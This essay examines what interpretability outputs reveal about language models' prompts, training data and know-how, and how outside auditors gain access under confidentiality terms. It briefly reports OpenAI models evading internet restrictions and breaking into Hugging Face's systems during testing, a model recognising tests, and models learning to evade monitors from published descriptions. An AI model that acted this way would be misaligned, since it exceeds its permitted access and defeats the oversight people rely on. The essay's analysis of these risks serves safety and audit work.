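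Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that data-protection rules for prompts should apply to stored activations too. This seems right for a complete set of activations from an open-weight model. A closed-model developer who published a few activations would reveal less, because outsiders don't have the weights these methods need. In practice, developers publish features, graphs and descriptions of activations, which the theorem doesn't cover.

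### Attention patterns and training data

Activations can also reveal whether a text was in the training data. A language model's attention weights determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Researchers have long displayed these weights as heat maps to show which words a model connects, so they are closer to an interpretability output than next-token scores are.

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns for membership inference. They expected that, on texts from its training data, a model's attention would be more sharply focused, change less erratically from layer to layer, and shift more when someone removed or replaced a few words. They trained a classifier on measurements of these properties and tested it on several open-weight models.

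The attack performed best on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where it had an AUC of 0.996 and identified 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures are far higher than most of the results for image and tabular models. They come from WikiMIA, a benchmark in which the members are older Wikipedia texts and the non-members describe more recent events. A classifier can do well on this benchmark partly by recognising the age of a text, so the figures probably overstate how much the model leaks about its training data.

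The researchers also tested a small model on computer code from another benchmark. They measured how well different signals separated members from non-members on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete separation. The best attention measurements scored 0.66 to 0.70, while older methods based on the model's predictions scored 0.51 to 0.56. Some of this advantage may come from selection, because the attention scores are the highest among many attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own attention pattern), while each older method produces only one score.

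The attack by Zaree and colleagues assumes full access to the model. Anyone with that access can compute the attention weights, so publishing heat maps for an open-weight model adds practically nothing to the leak. For a closed model, heat maps would be new information, but a single heat map in a paper contains much less than the attack used, which was a combination of measurements from many heads and layers, some of them on altered versions of the text.

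### What survives in a list of features or a description

An interpretability output is usually a compressed version of an activation, such as the list of active features from a sparse autoencoder or the text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Nobody seems to have measured how much of a prompt an outsider could recover from either.

The proof about activations doesn't settle the question, because different prompts can produce the same published list of active features. In the earlier example of an autoencoder with features for bridges, cooking and San Francisco, the activation (3, 4) became San Francisco at strength 5, and (6, 8) would become San Francisco at strength 10. If a paper listed only the names of active features, the two would look the same.

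The closest experiment on sparse summaries used images. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) compared pictures reconstructed from all of a network's activations at one layer with those reconstructed from only the largest 5%. Reconstructions of small photographs scored 0.559 with all the activations and 0.435 with the largest 5%, on a scale where 1 means identical to the original. When the attacker knew only which activations were among the largest 5%, not their values, the score was still 0.428.

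If autoencoder features behave similarly, the names of the active features could reveal nearly as much as names and strengths together. But the experiment used a network's own activations, each with a fixed place in the list, and it used images, which have a spatial layout that text lacks. The experiment shows that sparsity alone is weak protection, but it does not measure how many words a feature list would reveal.

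Researchers usually evaluate a verbal description of an activation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA for a Qwen model accounted for 70% of the variation in its activations, within the range that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. That figure doesn't show what share of the prompt could be recovered, because the remaining 30% could include the only trace of somebody's name or have nothing to do with the prompt's wording.

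Exact recovery of the input is much less likely from a text description of the activations than from the activations themselves. The guarantee that Nikolaou and colleagues proved holds only if any error in an activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens, and an activation rebuilt from a description probably has a much larger error.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues came closest to testing descriptions directly in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They studied earlier tools that give written answers to questions about a model's activations. To check whether these tools reveal anything beyond the prompt, they trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the same questions from the reconstructed text.

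The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency. Prompts reconstructed from every token's activations led to correct answers about 64% of the time on average, the same as a tool that worked from the activations. Prompts reconstructed from a single token's activation led to correct answers only 25–31% of the time, depending on the model that reconstructed them. An NLA also describes one activation at a time, so a single description probably reveals much less about a prompt than descriptions for every token would.

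Li and colleagues also found that the tools often answered from their own knowledge instead of the target model's. This makes the descriptions less reliable both as explanations and as a way to recover private text, because an attacker couldn't tell which details came from the prompt and which the tool had made up. Similarly, NLAs get the general theme right more often than the specifics, so a reader might learn that a user had asked about a medical condition but be unable to trust the name of the condition.

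A description can contain information that only a trained model can extract, as the early NLA runs that drifted into gibberish show. A proper test would therefore train an attacker on pairs of prompts and descriptions, then measure how many names, numbers and other details it recovers from new descriptions, compared with an attacker that knows only the general topic.

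## Whether the classifier findings apply to published interpretability work

Explanations have helped researchers copy image classifiers, identify training records and work out a stranger's income from a SHAP report. A list of features from a language model is an explanation too, so it may seem to follow that publishing one helps attackers in the same way. But the attacks on classifiers worked only under certain conditions. For a published interpretability output to help someone attack a language model,

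1. the output must contain the information the attack needs,
2. the recipient must be able to get outputs for inputs of their choosing, or the fixed release must be rich enough without that,
3. the model must be simple enough for the number of queries available,
4. the recipient must be able to act on what they learn, and
5. they must have had no other way to learn it.

The hypothetical lender's input gradient meets all of these conditions. The gradient for one loan application reveals the formula's weights, which a rival could use to rank applicants. Without the gradient, the rival would need many more applications to work out the weights.

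Each condition needs its own evidence for language models, and very little exists. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks on explanations of text or language models. They call for tests designed for each kind of data and warn against extrapolating from images and tables.

### Competitors, misusers and people after private text

Whether the conditions hold depends on what the attacker wants. A rival that copies the lender's formula has the lender's whole product, but a competitor of an AI company rarely needs an exact copy of a model. It may want a capability, such as programming, which it can get by training a student model on enough good answers. Or it may want research know-how for its next model, which a single sentence about a training method might provide.

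People who misuse a model want it to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The nearest equivalent in the classifier research is evasion, since a monitor that flags dangerous requests is a classifier. Researchers have used knowledge of models' internals to get past their refusals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that published findings could also help some attackers avoid monitors, but they give no measurements. Published descriptions of monitors can also reach later models through training data, and in experiments, models trained on such descriptions evaded a monitor more often.

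Other attackers want private text, such as a user's prompt or a document from the training data. To recover a prompt, they would need an explanation of that prompt. Feature lists for sentences they wrote themselves would contain none of the user's words, no matter how many they collected.

### Which signals have a counterpart

Oksuz and colleagues identify six ways in which attackers have used explanations. Not all of them have an obvious counterpart among interpretability outputs.

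| What the explanation gave the attacker | Example from classifiers | Nearest counterpart in language models |
|---|---|---|
| The slope of the model's output | Input gradients | Attribution graphs, which use gradients but cover one prompt |
| Points near the decision boundary | Counterfactuals | None in the main releases |
| Guidance on what to query next | LIME and SHAP scores | Active features, if the recipient chooses the prompt |
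| Extra material for training a copy | Feature attributions | Reasoning traces |
| Signs that a record was in the training data | The spread of a gradient | Attention patterns |
| A way back to the input | SHAP reports and heat maps | Complete activations |

Researchers have tested attacks on reasoning traces, attention patterns and complete activations, which developers of closed models mostly keep private. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the risk from the features, graphs and text descriptions that the developers do publish.

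Oksuz and colleagues conclude that added detail makes an attack easier when it preserves the information that the attack uses. More detail therefore doesn't necessarily mean more risk. For instance, a text description that gets a prompt's theme right but its details wrong could help a researcher more than someone trying to recover the prompt.

### Access, complexity and use

Most of the attacks that copied classifiers relied on the attacker choosing the inputs. An attacker doesn't need to choose them if a fixed release covers enough inputs, as a published decision tree does by giving an answer for every possible one. A system card with a few dozen excerpts covers almost none of the prompts a language model might receive.

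The effect of model complexity is harder to judge. Milli and colleagues found that gradients saved fewer queries on larger networks, but the largest they tested was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The largest Gemma 3 model has over 2,000 times as many, and nobody seems to have tested whether explanations would help in copying a model that large. The answer would matter less to a competitor who wants only programming skill, since a student model can learn that without matching the original on everything else.

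Recipients also differ in what they can do with a finding. Someone who has a model's weights can change its computations directly, whereas someone using a closed model through a chat window can change only the prompt. A company with thousands of processors can test a new training method that would be useless to a hobbyist.

Marginal leakage is information that the recipient had no other way to learn. This condition often determines whether an explanation of a language model leaks anything, because the model's ordinary answers already reveal a great deal and some models have public weights.

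### A full set of tools for an open-weight model

Gemma Scope 2 meets most of the conditions, since anyone can run its tools on any text and use the results to change Gemma 3. But the tools can't help anyone copy the model, because everyone who downloads Gemma 3 already has all its parameters.

People could also train similar tools themselves, so the release mainly saves them work and computing power. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, a related kind of tool, for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time. A large company could easily spare the computing power, but the requirement might well stop a hobbyist. The marginal leakage from the same download is therefore larger for people with fewer resources. Safety researchers with small budgets benefit too.

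The tools could still leak information that isn't in the public model. Google DeepMind trained them partly on text that outsiders can't look up, and an autoencoder might retain traces of that text. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

Interpretability tools for an open-weight model might also help someone attack a closed one. In Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment, simulated attackers evaded a malware detector by using explanations of a similar detector of their own. The experiment doesn't show that language models resemble one another closely enough for this to work, but if they do, studying Gemma could reveal something useful about Claude even if Anthropic withheld Claude's features.

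### One attribution graph from a closed model

The published graph of Claude Opus 4.6 doing a sum gives outsiders something they could not get any other way, a condition that Gemma Scope 2 mostly fails. But Anthropic chose the prompt, and nobody outside the company can make a second graph to compare with it.

By a rough count, one graph is far from revealing a whole model. Suppose a graph contains 100,000 numbers, including the strength of every feature and link. Claude's size is secret, but the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so matching that count would take 270,000 such graphs.

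The argument is more exact in bits. A release of B bits can distinguish at most

2^B

models from one another. If each number in the graph takes up 16 bits, B is 1.6 million. At the same precision, Gemma's parameters take up 432 billion bits. Even if someone rounded them to 4 bits each to save memory, they would take up 108 billion, which is 67,500 times as many as the graph has. So no method, however clever, could work out all the parameters from the graph alone.

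This limit applies to an attacker who starts without knowing the parameters. If someone already knew that a product used one of eight public models, three bits could be enough to identify which one.

A graph is also an indirect description of the model. *Circuit Tracing*, which presents the method, explains that the graph traces a replacement model, in which more interpretable components stand in for parts of the original. Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can compute the same output in different ways, so a replacement may contain features and connections that the original lacks. Someone who treated every link as a fact about Claude would probably copy some mistakes.

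The count doesn't rule out imitation, because a copy can give mostly the same answers without having the original's parameters, as the copies of digit classifiers did. How much a student model can learn depends on how many useful examples it gets, and one graph of one sum gives a competitor very little to imitate, less than it would get by asking Claude to do a thousand sums.

A small part of a model can, however, account for much of what it does with a particular input. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small portion of a language model's computation could reproduce the top of its output distribution, the next tokens to which it assigns the highest probability. A compact diagram might therefore describe that part of the model's behaviour quite well. But the extracted portion was made of the model's own components, and an outsider with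 only a diagram of them could not run them.

The count also doesn't limit how useful a hint can be, since a hint's value has little to do with its length. Suppose a company is choosing between two training methods that would each cost €2 million to test. A single bit of information about which one a successful rival uses could save it the cost of a failed test. The graph of the sum doesn't reveal anything of this kind, but another interpretability finding might.

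### A public interface to a closed model

If a company let anyone enter a prompt and see which features it activated in a closed model, that interface would meet more of the conditions than either Gemma Scope 2 or a single graph. Users would choose the inputs, and they would have no other way to see the features. Goodfire and Neuronpedia have offered such interfaces for open-weight models, but users of those models could have computed the features themselves.

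Users could also collect a lot of data. If the interface returned the 50 most active features for each token and the strength of each, a 1,000-token prompt would produce 100,000 numbers. After 270,000 prompts, a user would have as many numbers as the largest Gemma 3 model has parameters. The reported campaigns to collect Claude's outputs involved many more exchanges than that.

At that point, counting would no longer rule out exact recovery, but recovery might still be impossible. Many of the numbers would repeat information from earlier prompts, and a list of the top features leaves out part of every activation. The theorem by Milli and colleagues doesn't apply here because it covers exact gradients from a network with one hidden layer. Nobody seems to have published a way to turn feature lists into the weights of a large language model.

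Feature lists seem more likely to be useful as extra training material for a student model, as attributions were for copies of image classifiers. Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that could help settle such questions. It would put the same task behind several interfaces, each returning something different, such as only a category, scores, attributions or counterfactuals, and give every attacker the same background knowledge. Adding an interface that returns features would show how much they help an attacker beyond the model's answers.

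Claims that a new interface is safe need checking against what the interface returns. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI companies should let customers prompt a model with lists of numbers as well as words. They think this would add no fundamentally new risk, because outsiders would still see only the model's answers. The new inputs might help someone find a particular behaviour faster but wouldn't increase what the answers could reveal in principle. This argument assumes that the model's internal activations stay hidden, so it wouldn't cover an interface that returned features.

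The distinction between speeding up an attack and giving the attacker new information also offers limited reassurance. Gradients, too, may only reduce the number of queries an attacker needs, but a large enough reduction can make an impractical attack practical. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that the risks are equal.

An interface like this wouldn't show users anyone else's prompts. But if the company stored the feature lists or customers posted them online, the lists might reveal something about the prompts behind them. The company would be wise to protect them like the lender's letters until someone measures how much they reveal. If the company's monitors relied on the same features, misusers could also learn something from the interface about how the monitors work.

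### Know-how that fits in a sentence

AI companies have reason to worry about small disclosures even if nobody can rebuild a model from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how companies could protect know-how that materially improves AI systems. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

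A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relationship between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

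The value of a leaked idea depends on who receives it. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model straight away, but a training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers. A recipient without these could still sell the idea to a company that has them. That company could use it in several generations of models, so some ideas may be worth more than any single model. Other ideas lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them independently.

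RAND's examples of valuable know-how include model designs, training methods and ways to run models more cheaply, but no interpretability findings. Whether such findings count depends largely on how often they help people build better models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, found that they had rarely done so but listed some exceptions. One was research on induction heads, components that recognise a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as before. This research inspired several changes to model architecture. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also credits long study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements, though it counts informal analysis as interpretability.

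People disagree about how much these examples prove. H3, an architecture influenced by the work on induction heads, led some people concerned about AI safety to ask whether researchers should publish such findings at all. In the discussion of *Interpretability externalities case study*, one commenter thought that H3 should hardly change anyone's mind either way. Another comment was that almost all attempts to build extra structure into neural networks eventually lose to simpler methods with more computing power. If so, an interpretability finding that suggests a clever new design will usually be worth little to a competitor.

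Findings about a closed model can also reveal how its developer trained it. Anthropic's account of why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian disclosed a fault in the model's training data. Knowing about that fault helps competitors little, but an equally brief account of something that worked well could help them much more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection but take no position on which ideas a company should protect. From the second level up, public interfaces shouldn't reveal the internal structure of sensitive know-how. The fourth level, meant to withstand most operations by leading state-backed groups, includes reviewing publications before release. The experts the team consulted largely agreed that the stricter measures would be costly, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it.

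### Arguments over what to publish

Some supporters of interpretability research would share findings that could advance capabilities only with people who promise not to use them that way. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* agreed that researchers should probably hold back work they strongly suspect will advance capabilities. But the commenter saw no reason for general caution about interpretability, since the same advice would apply to any research. The commenter's rule seems sensible when the risk is obvious in advance, but it is less helpful for basic findings such as induction heads, whose uses became clear only after publication.

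One argument for openness about safeguards is that defenders learn from publication too. Barez and colleagues argue that publication lets outsiders check results, repeat them and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In their hypothetical example, a safety team finds no mechanism for deception in a model, but has examined only 30% of the model's computations. Other researchers can point out the gap if the team publishes its methods, but readers who see only the conclusion may think the model is safer than it is.

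*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models that look for security flaws in code. It acknowledges that attackers could use its findings to write flawed code that such a model would miss. It still favours transparency for security-critical tools, because the people who rely on them need to understand when the tools fail. It recommends testing the tools against attackers who know about the findings and watching for attempts at evasion.

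Secrecy is also weak protection. People can study open-weight models, work out explanations from a closed model's answers, or learn from former employees. Barez and colleagues therefore suggest combining several kinds of safeguards and testing them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. Cryptographers likewise design systems to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key.

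A safeguard in a language model may be much harder to repair than a stolen cryptographic key is to replace. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to work with developers to fix a flaw before publishing its details, and sometimes not to publish a detailed analysis at all. Fixing the flaw first works well when the repair is simple, like the interface changes that OpenAI and Google made in response to Carlini and colleagues. But fixing a weakness in how a model learned to refuse requests might require new training, which could cause other problems.

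Open-weight models are the hardest to repair. A developer can release a corrected version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A detailed account of how such a model's safeguards fail could help people misuse it for as long as those copies remain in use, which is a good reason to withhold the account or leave out details. A graph of how Claude does a sum doesn't raise this concern, because it doesn't show how to get past a safeguard.

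## Outside auditors as recipients

A developer that keeps a finding from the public can still show it to an auditor, an outsider who checks whether an AI system, or the company behind it, meets some standard. Auditors often want the material that would be riskiest to publish, such as complete activations, unedited reasoning traces and training records. Unlike with most attackers in the security literature, the company knows who the auditors are and where they work, and it can make them sign a contract before it shows them anything.

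### What answers alone can't show

For years, outside testers of the leading models could mostly just type prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer does. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits with only this access miss too much. They distinguish five levels of access and name some of them with the terms security researchers use for how much an attacker knows.

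| Level | What the auditor gets | At the hypothetical lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input | Decisions on invented applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as probabilities or activations | The score behind each decision |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the model, but no copy of its parameters | Gradients computed on the lender's server |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights | The formula |
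| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data and internal test results | The records of past customers and notes on how the lender chose its weights |

The last level is separate from the others. An auditor could have the lender's notes without its formula, or the formula without the notes.

Queries cover only a tiny sample of what a system might do. Suppose a model fails on one input in 1,000. The chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is

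(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is still about 5% when n is 3,000. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an auditor could say with 95% confidence that the model fails on less than about one input in 1,000. A service that answers a million questions a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

Even this modest conclusion assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently recognised some benchmark problems as tests. Apollo Research (2026), which examines whether models covertly work against their developers, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. It therefore wants outside evaluators to have white-box access.

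Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. If the auditor can only query the model, they have to collect answers and look for a pattern. Access to activations lets them train a classifier to detect from the model's internals whether the user is conservative or liberal. If this fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed, but the test covers more than the particular questions the auditor thought to ask.

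White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which means training it further. A small amount of fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to train out, and an auditor who can only send prompts may never find those abilities.

Documents can reveal problems that no analysis of the finished model would. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, an auditor who knows this can look for biases it might have caused. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version before release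 could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier.

### Starting from the least access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should get at least black-box access, and that the purpose of the audit should determine how much more they get. Auditors can query a system without the company revealing its algorithms or data, and they can use the same test on systems with different designs. They can also easily repeat queries often. A bad answer clearly comes from the system itself, whereas a worrying line in a design document may have had no effect on what the system does.

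Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test to decide what else an auditor needs. One of their examples is a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. An auditor could send a hiring program pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence overturns it, is that the program treats both alike. They compare this to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the auditor accepts a 5% false-positive rate, about one fair program in 20 will fail.

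What the law presumes also affects who wants the auditor to have more access. If a program is presumed fair, the auditor has to find evidence of bias and will want to see the model's internals. A presumption of bias gives the company a reason to open its files, because it has to show that the program is fair.

Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues warn that a company that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. For example, the hiring firm could make its program ignore names on CVs that resemble the auditor's test CVs while still marking women down on others.

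The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Neither proposes publishing model weights, and in both, harder questions can justify deeper access. They differ mainly over where to start. Cen and Alur weigh each increase in access against trade secrets, security and the auditor's budget, and think that access to the whole training process is often unnecessary. That seems right for the hiring program, but it is much less convincing for a model that might recognise that it is being tested.

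### Analysis without a copy

More access generally makes it easier for an auditor to rebuild the system. One precaution is to let auditors analyse the model without downloading it, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The company would run the auditor's code on its own servers and return the results. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and data, and the company then runs them on the real model and data.

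This doesn't work for the hypothetical lender, whose formula a single gradient would reveal. Casper and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. A few of a model's weights are unlikely to help anyone much, but weights multiplied by activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters, even though no weight appears on its own. They conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. They want a procedure in which a company can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

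Alternatively, an AI company could give auditors full access to the model in a secure room on its own premises, under contracts that forbid disclosure. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors routinely read their clients' confidential accounts. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make the risk of leaks comparable to that from the company's own employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk in one respect, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

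In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues at GovAI, an AI policy institute, describe how such visits could work. In what they call an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. They think working on site allows stronger physical security than working remotely. But evaluators in an office can also pick up know-how by overhearing conversations and seeing other people's screens, since a valuable idea can be short enough to remember.

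### Matching controls to risks

An embedded auditor is closer to a privileged insider than to the customers and strangers considered in most studies of explanations. Query limits do little against someone whose job is to examine the model thoroughly. The controls below come mainly from Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues, and ordinary practice for confidential records.

| Risk | Main controls | What remains |
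|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a draft report or working notes | Notes stay on the company's machines; encryption, few readers and a deletion date | Copies sent to directors or regulators |
| An auditor is careless or dishonest | Vetting, supervision, confidentiality contracts and a waiting period before work for a competitor | Whatever the auditor remembers |
| An intruder takes over an auditor's account | Company devices, narrow permissions and activity logs | Anything the account could open before someone noticed |
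| Activation logs contain users' words | Invented prompts where possible; the same protection for activations as for the text itself | Questions that only real conversations can answer |
| The published report helps attackers or competitors | Time to fix flaws, narrow redactions and results without working examples | Readers can't check the evidence left out |

Activation logs can expose users' prompts, even though they look like meaningless numbers. Researchers have recovered prompts exactly from complete activations using the model's weights, and a white-box auditor could have both. Removing names from the log file wouldn't hide a name in the prompt itself. Invented patients are often enough to test how a model handles requests for medical advice. Measuring how often real users get bad advice requires real conversations, and the auditor should see no more of them than necessary.

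In the published report, it helps to separate how serious a problem is from how to exploit it. Suppose an auditor finds that a monitor misses 30 of 500 dangerous requests, and that nearly all of the 30 are phrased in the same way. The report could give the 6% miss rate and leave out the phrasing until the company has repaired the monitor. Readers could then judge how serious the fault is, but the report wouldn't tell misusers which phrasing gets past the monitor.

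Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, because questions a developer has seen may no longer measure anything. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise discuss safeguards for evaluators alongside those for the developer's data. Keeping tests private is harder on supervised machines, because the logs that would reveal an auditor copying a file could also show the company every test the auditor runs. The company could then use those tests to train its next model.

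### Four agreements with OpenAI

The first embedded assessments were small. According to Charnock and colleagues, one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

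Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for three of them at length. The fourth, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its own terms.

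| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
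| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, unedited reasoning traces, selected tests and transcripts |

A training checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. METR chooses its own priorities within the selected run. It also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI on a further test of the company's monitors, linked to a proposal METR published in October.

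Only Goodfire's part is described mainly as interpretability work, and it is the least like an audit. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of the findings and will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It is still the most relevant of the four to the question of what interpretability outputs leak, because an outside company will be looking directly at the internals of a closed model.

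The fullest public account of the conditions outside auditors work under is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each member of the team, supplies the devices and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs and workspace, and will report which requests OpenAI turned down and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

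Outside researchers had the same complaint about the programme as a whole. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before they talk substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

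These restrictions limit leaks. Slack at an AI company presumably contains much unpublished know-how, most of it irrelevant to any audit. But Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and auditors can't request information they don't know to ask for. A company could reduce leaks without cutting off Slack access entirely, for instance by opening only the channels about safety tests and monitoring.

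### Who decides what the public reads

Transluce and Apollo will write their own reports, and OpenAI can ask for changes before publication. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". This category is broad because nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is non-public. If the two sides disagree, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings.

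Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, allow OpenAI to request the redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

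That right gives readers some protection. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator that nobody checks a monitor's alerts at weekends. The evaluator could look for proof in the alert records. If the evaluator had no access to the records and OpenAI wouldn't confirm the claim, readers would learn that the report was missing something, but not that the missing information was about weekends.

Transluce is more restricted in one respect, because the agreement forbids it to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will test at least one of them. Charnock and colleagues consider internal use a high priority because companies let their most capable models do safety-critical work internally, and the Hugging Face incident began in internal testing. So the public may learn least about the models that auditors have the strongest reason to examine.

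### "One part of one model's training"

The arrangement with Apollo led to a dispute over its scope within three weeks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while they were still talking.

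Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced in November, which was already less than Altman had promised in September, and too little to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of Apollo's own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

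The published terms support part of each side's case. OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage of the work, which leaves it a lot of room to choose. But the announcement refers to models and checkpoints in the plural, and one of the four claims it lists for Apollo to assess is that models haven't tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training can't show whether that is true. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI always intended such a narrow start without seeing the agreement itself, and talks were continuing in early December.

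The public knows about the dispute because Apollo was free to describe the limits on its work. Under an ordinary confidentiality contract, the public might have seen no sign of the dispute until a thin report appeared months later.

Auditors also depend on what a company's employees are willing to tell them. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak as freely as before. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but if employees do become more cautious, outside auditors will learn less, whatever their contracts allow.

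### The case for confidentiality, and the case against

Apollo Research argues that a third party can review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible without revealing the details. For example, an auditor might read 10,000 training transcripts and report that the model was not rewarded for deception in any of them. That conclusion would help a competitor very little, and the people whose words appear in the transcripts would keep their privacy.

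Delaying publication can also be reasonable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This protects users when the finding is a weakness in a safeguard. But publishing a finding that managers ignored a warning doesn't help anyone attack the model, so delaying it protects only the company.

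A company has good reason to treat the second kind of finding as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may fear legal trouble or damage to their reputation from what evaluators uncover. Readers usually can't tell whether a redacted paragraph would have helped a thief or embarrassed the company.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers only a narrow right to redact. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Detailed reports would appear at least every three months, and the developer would have to publish which recommendations it plans to follow. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government body if the company's own oversight failed.

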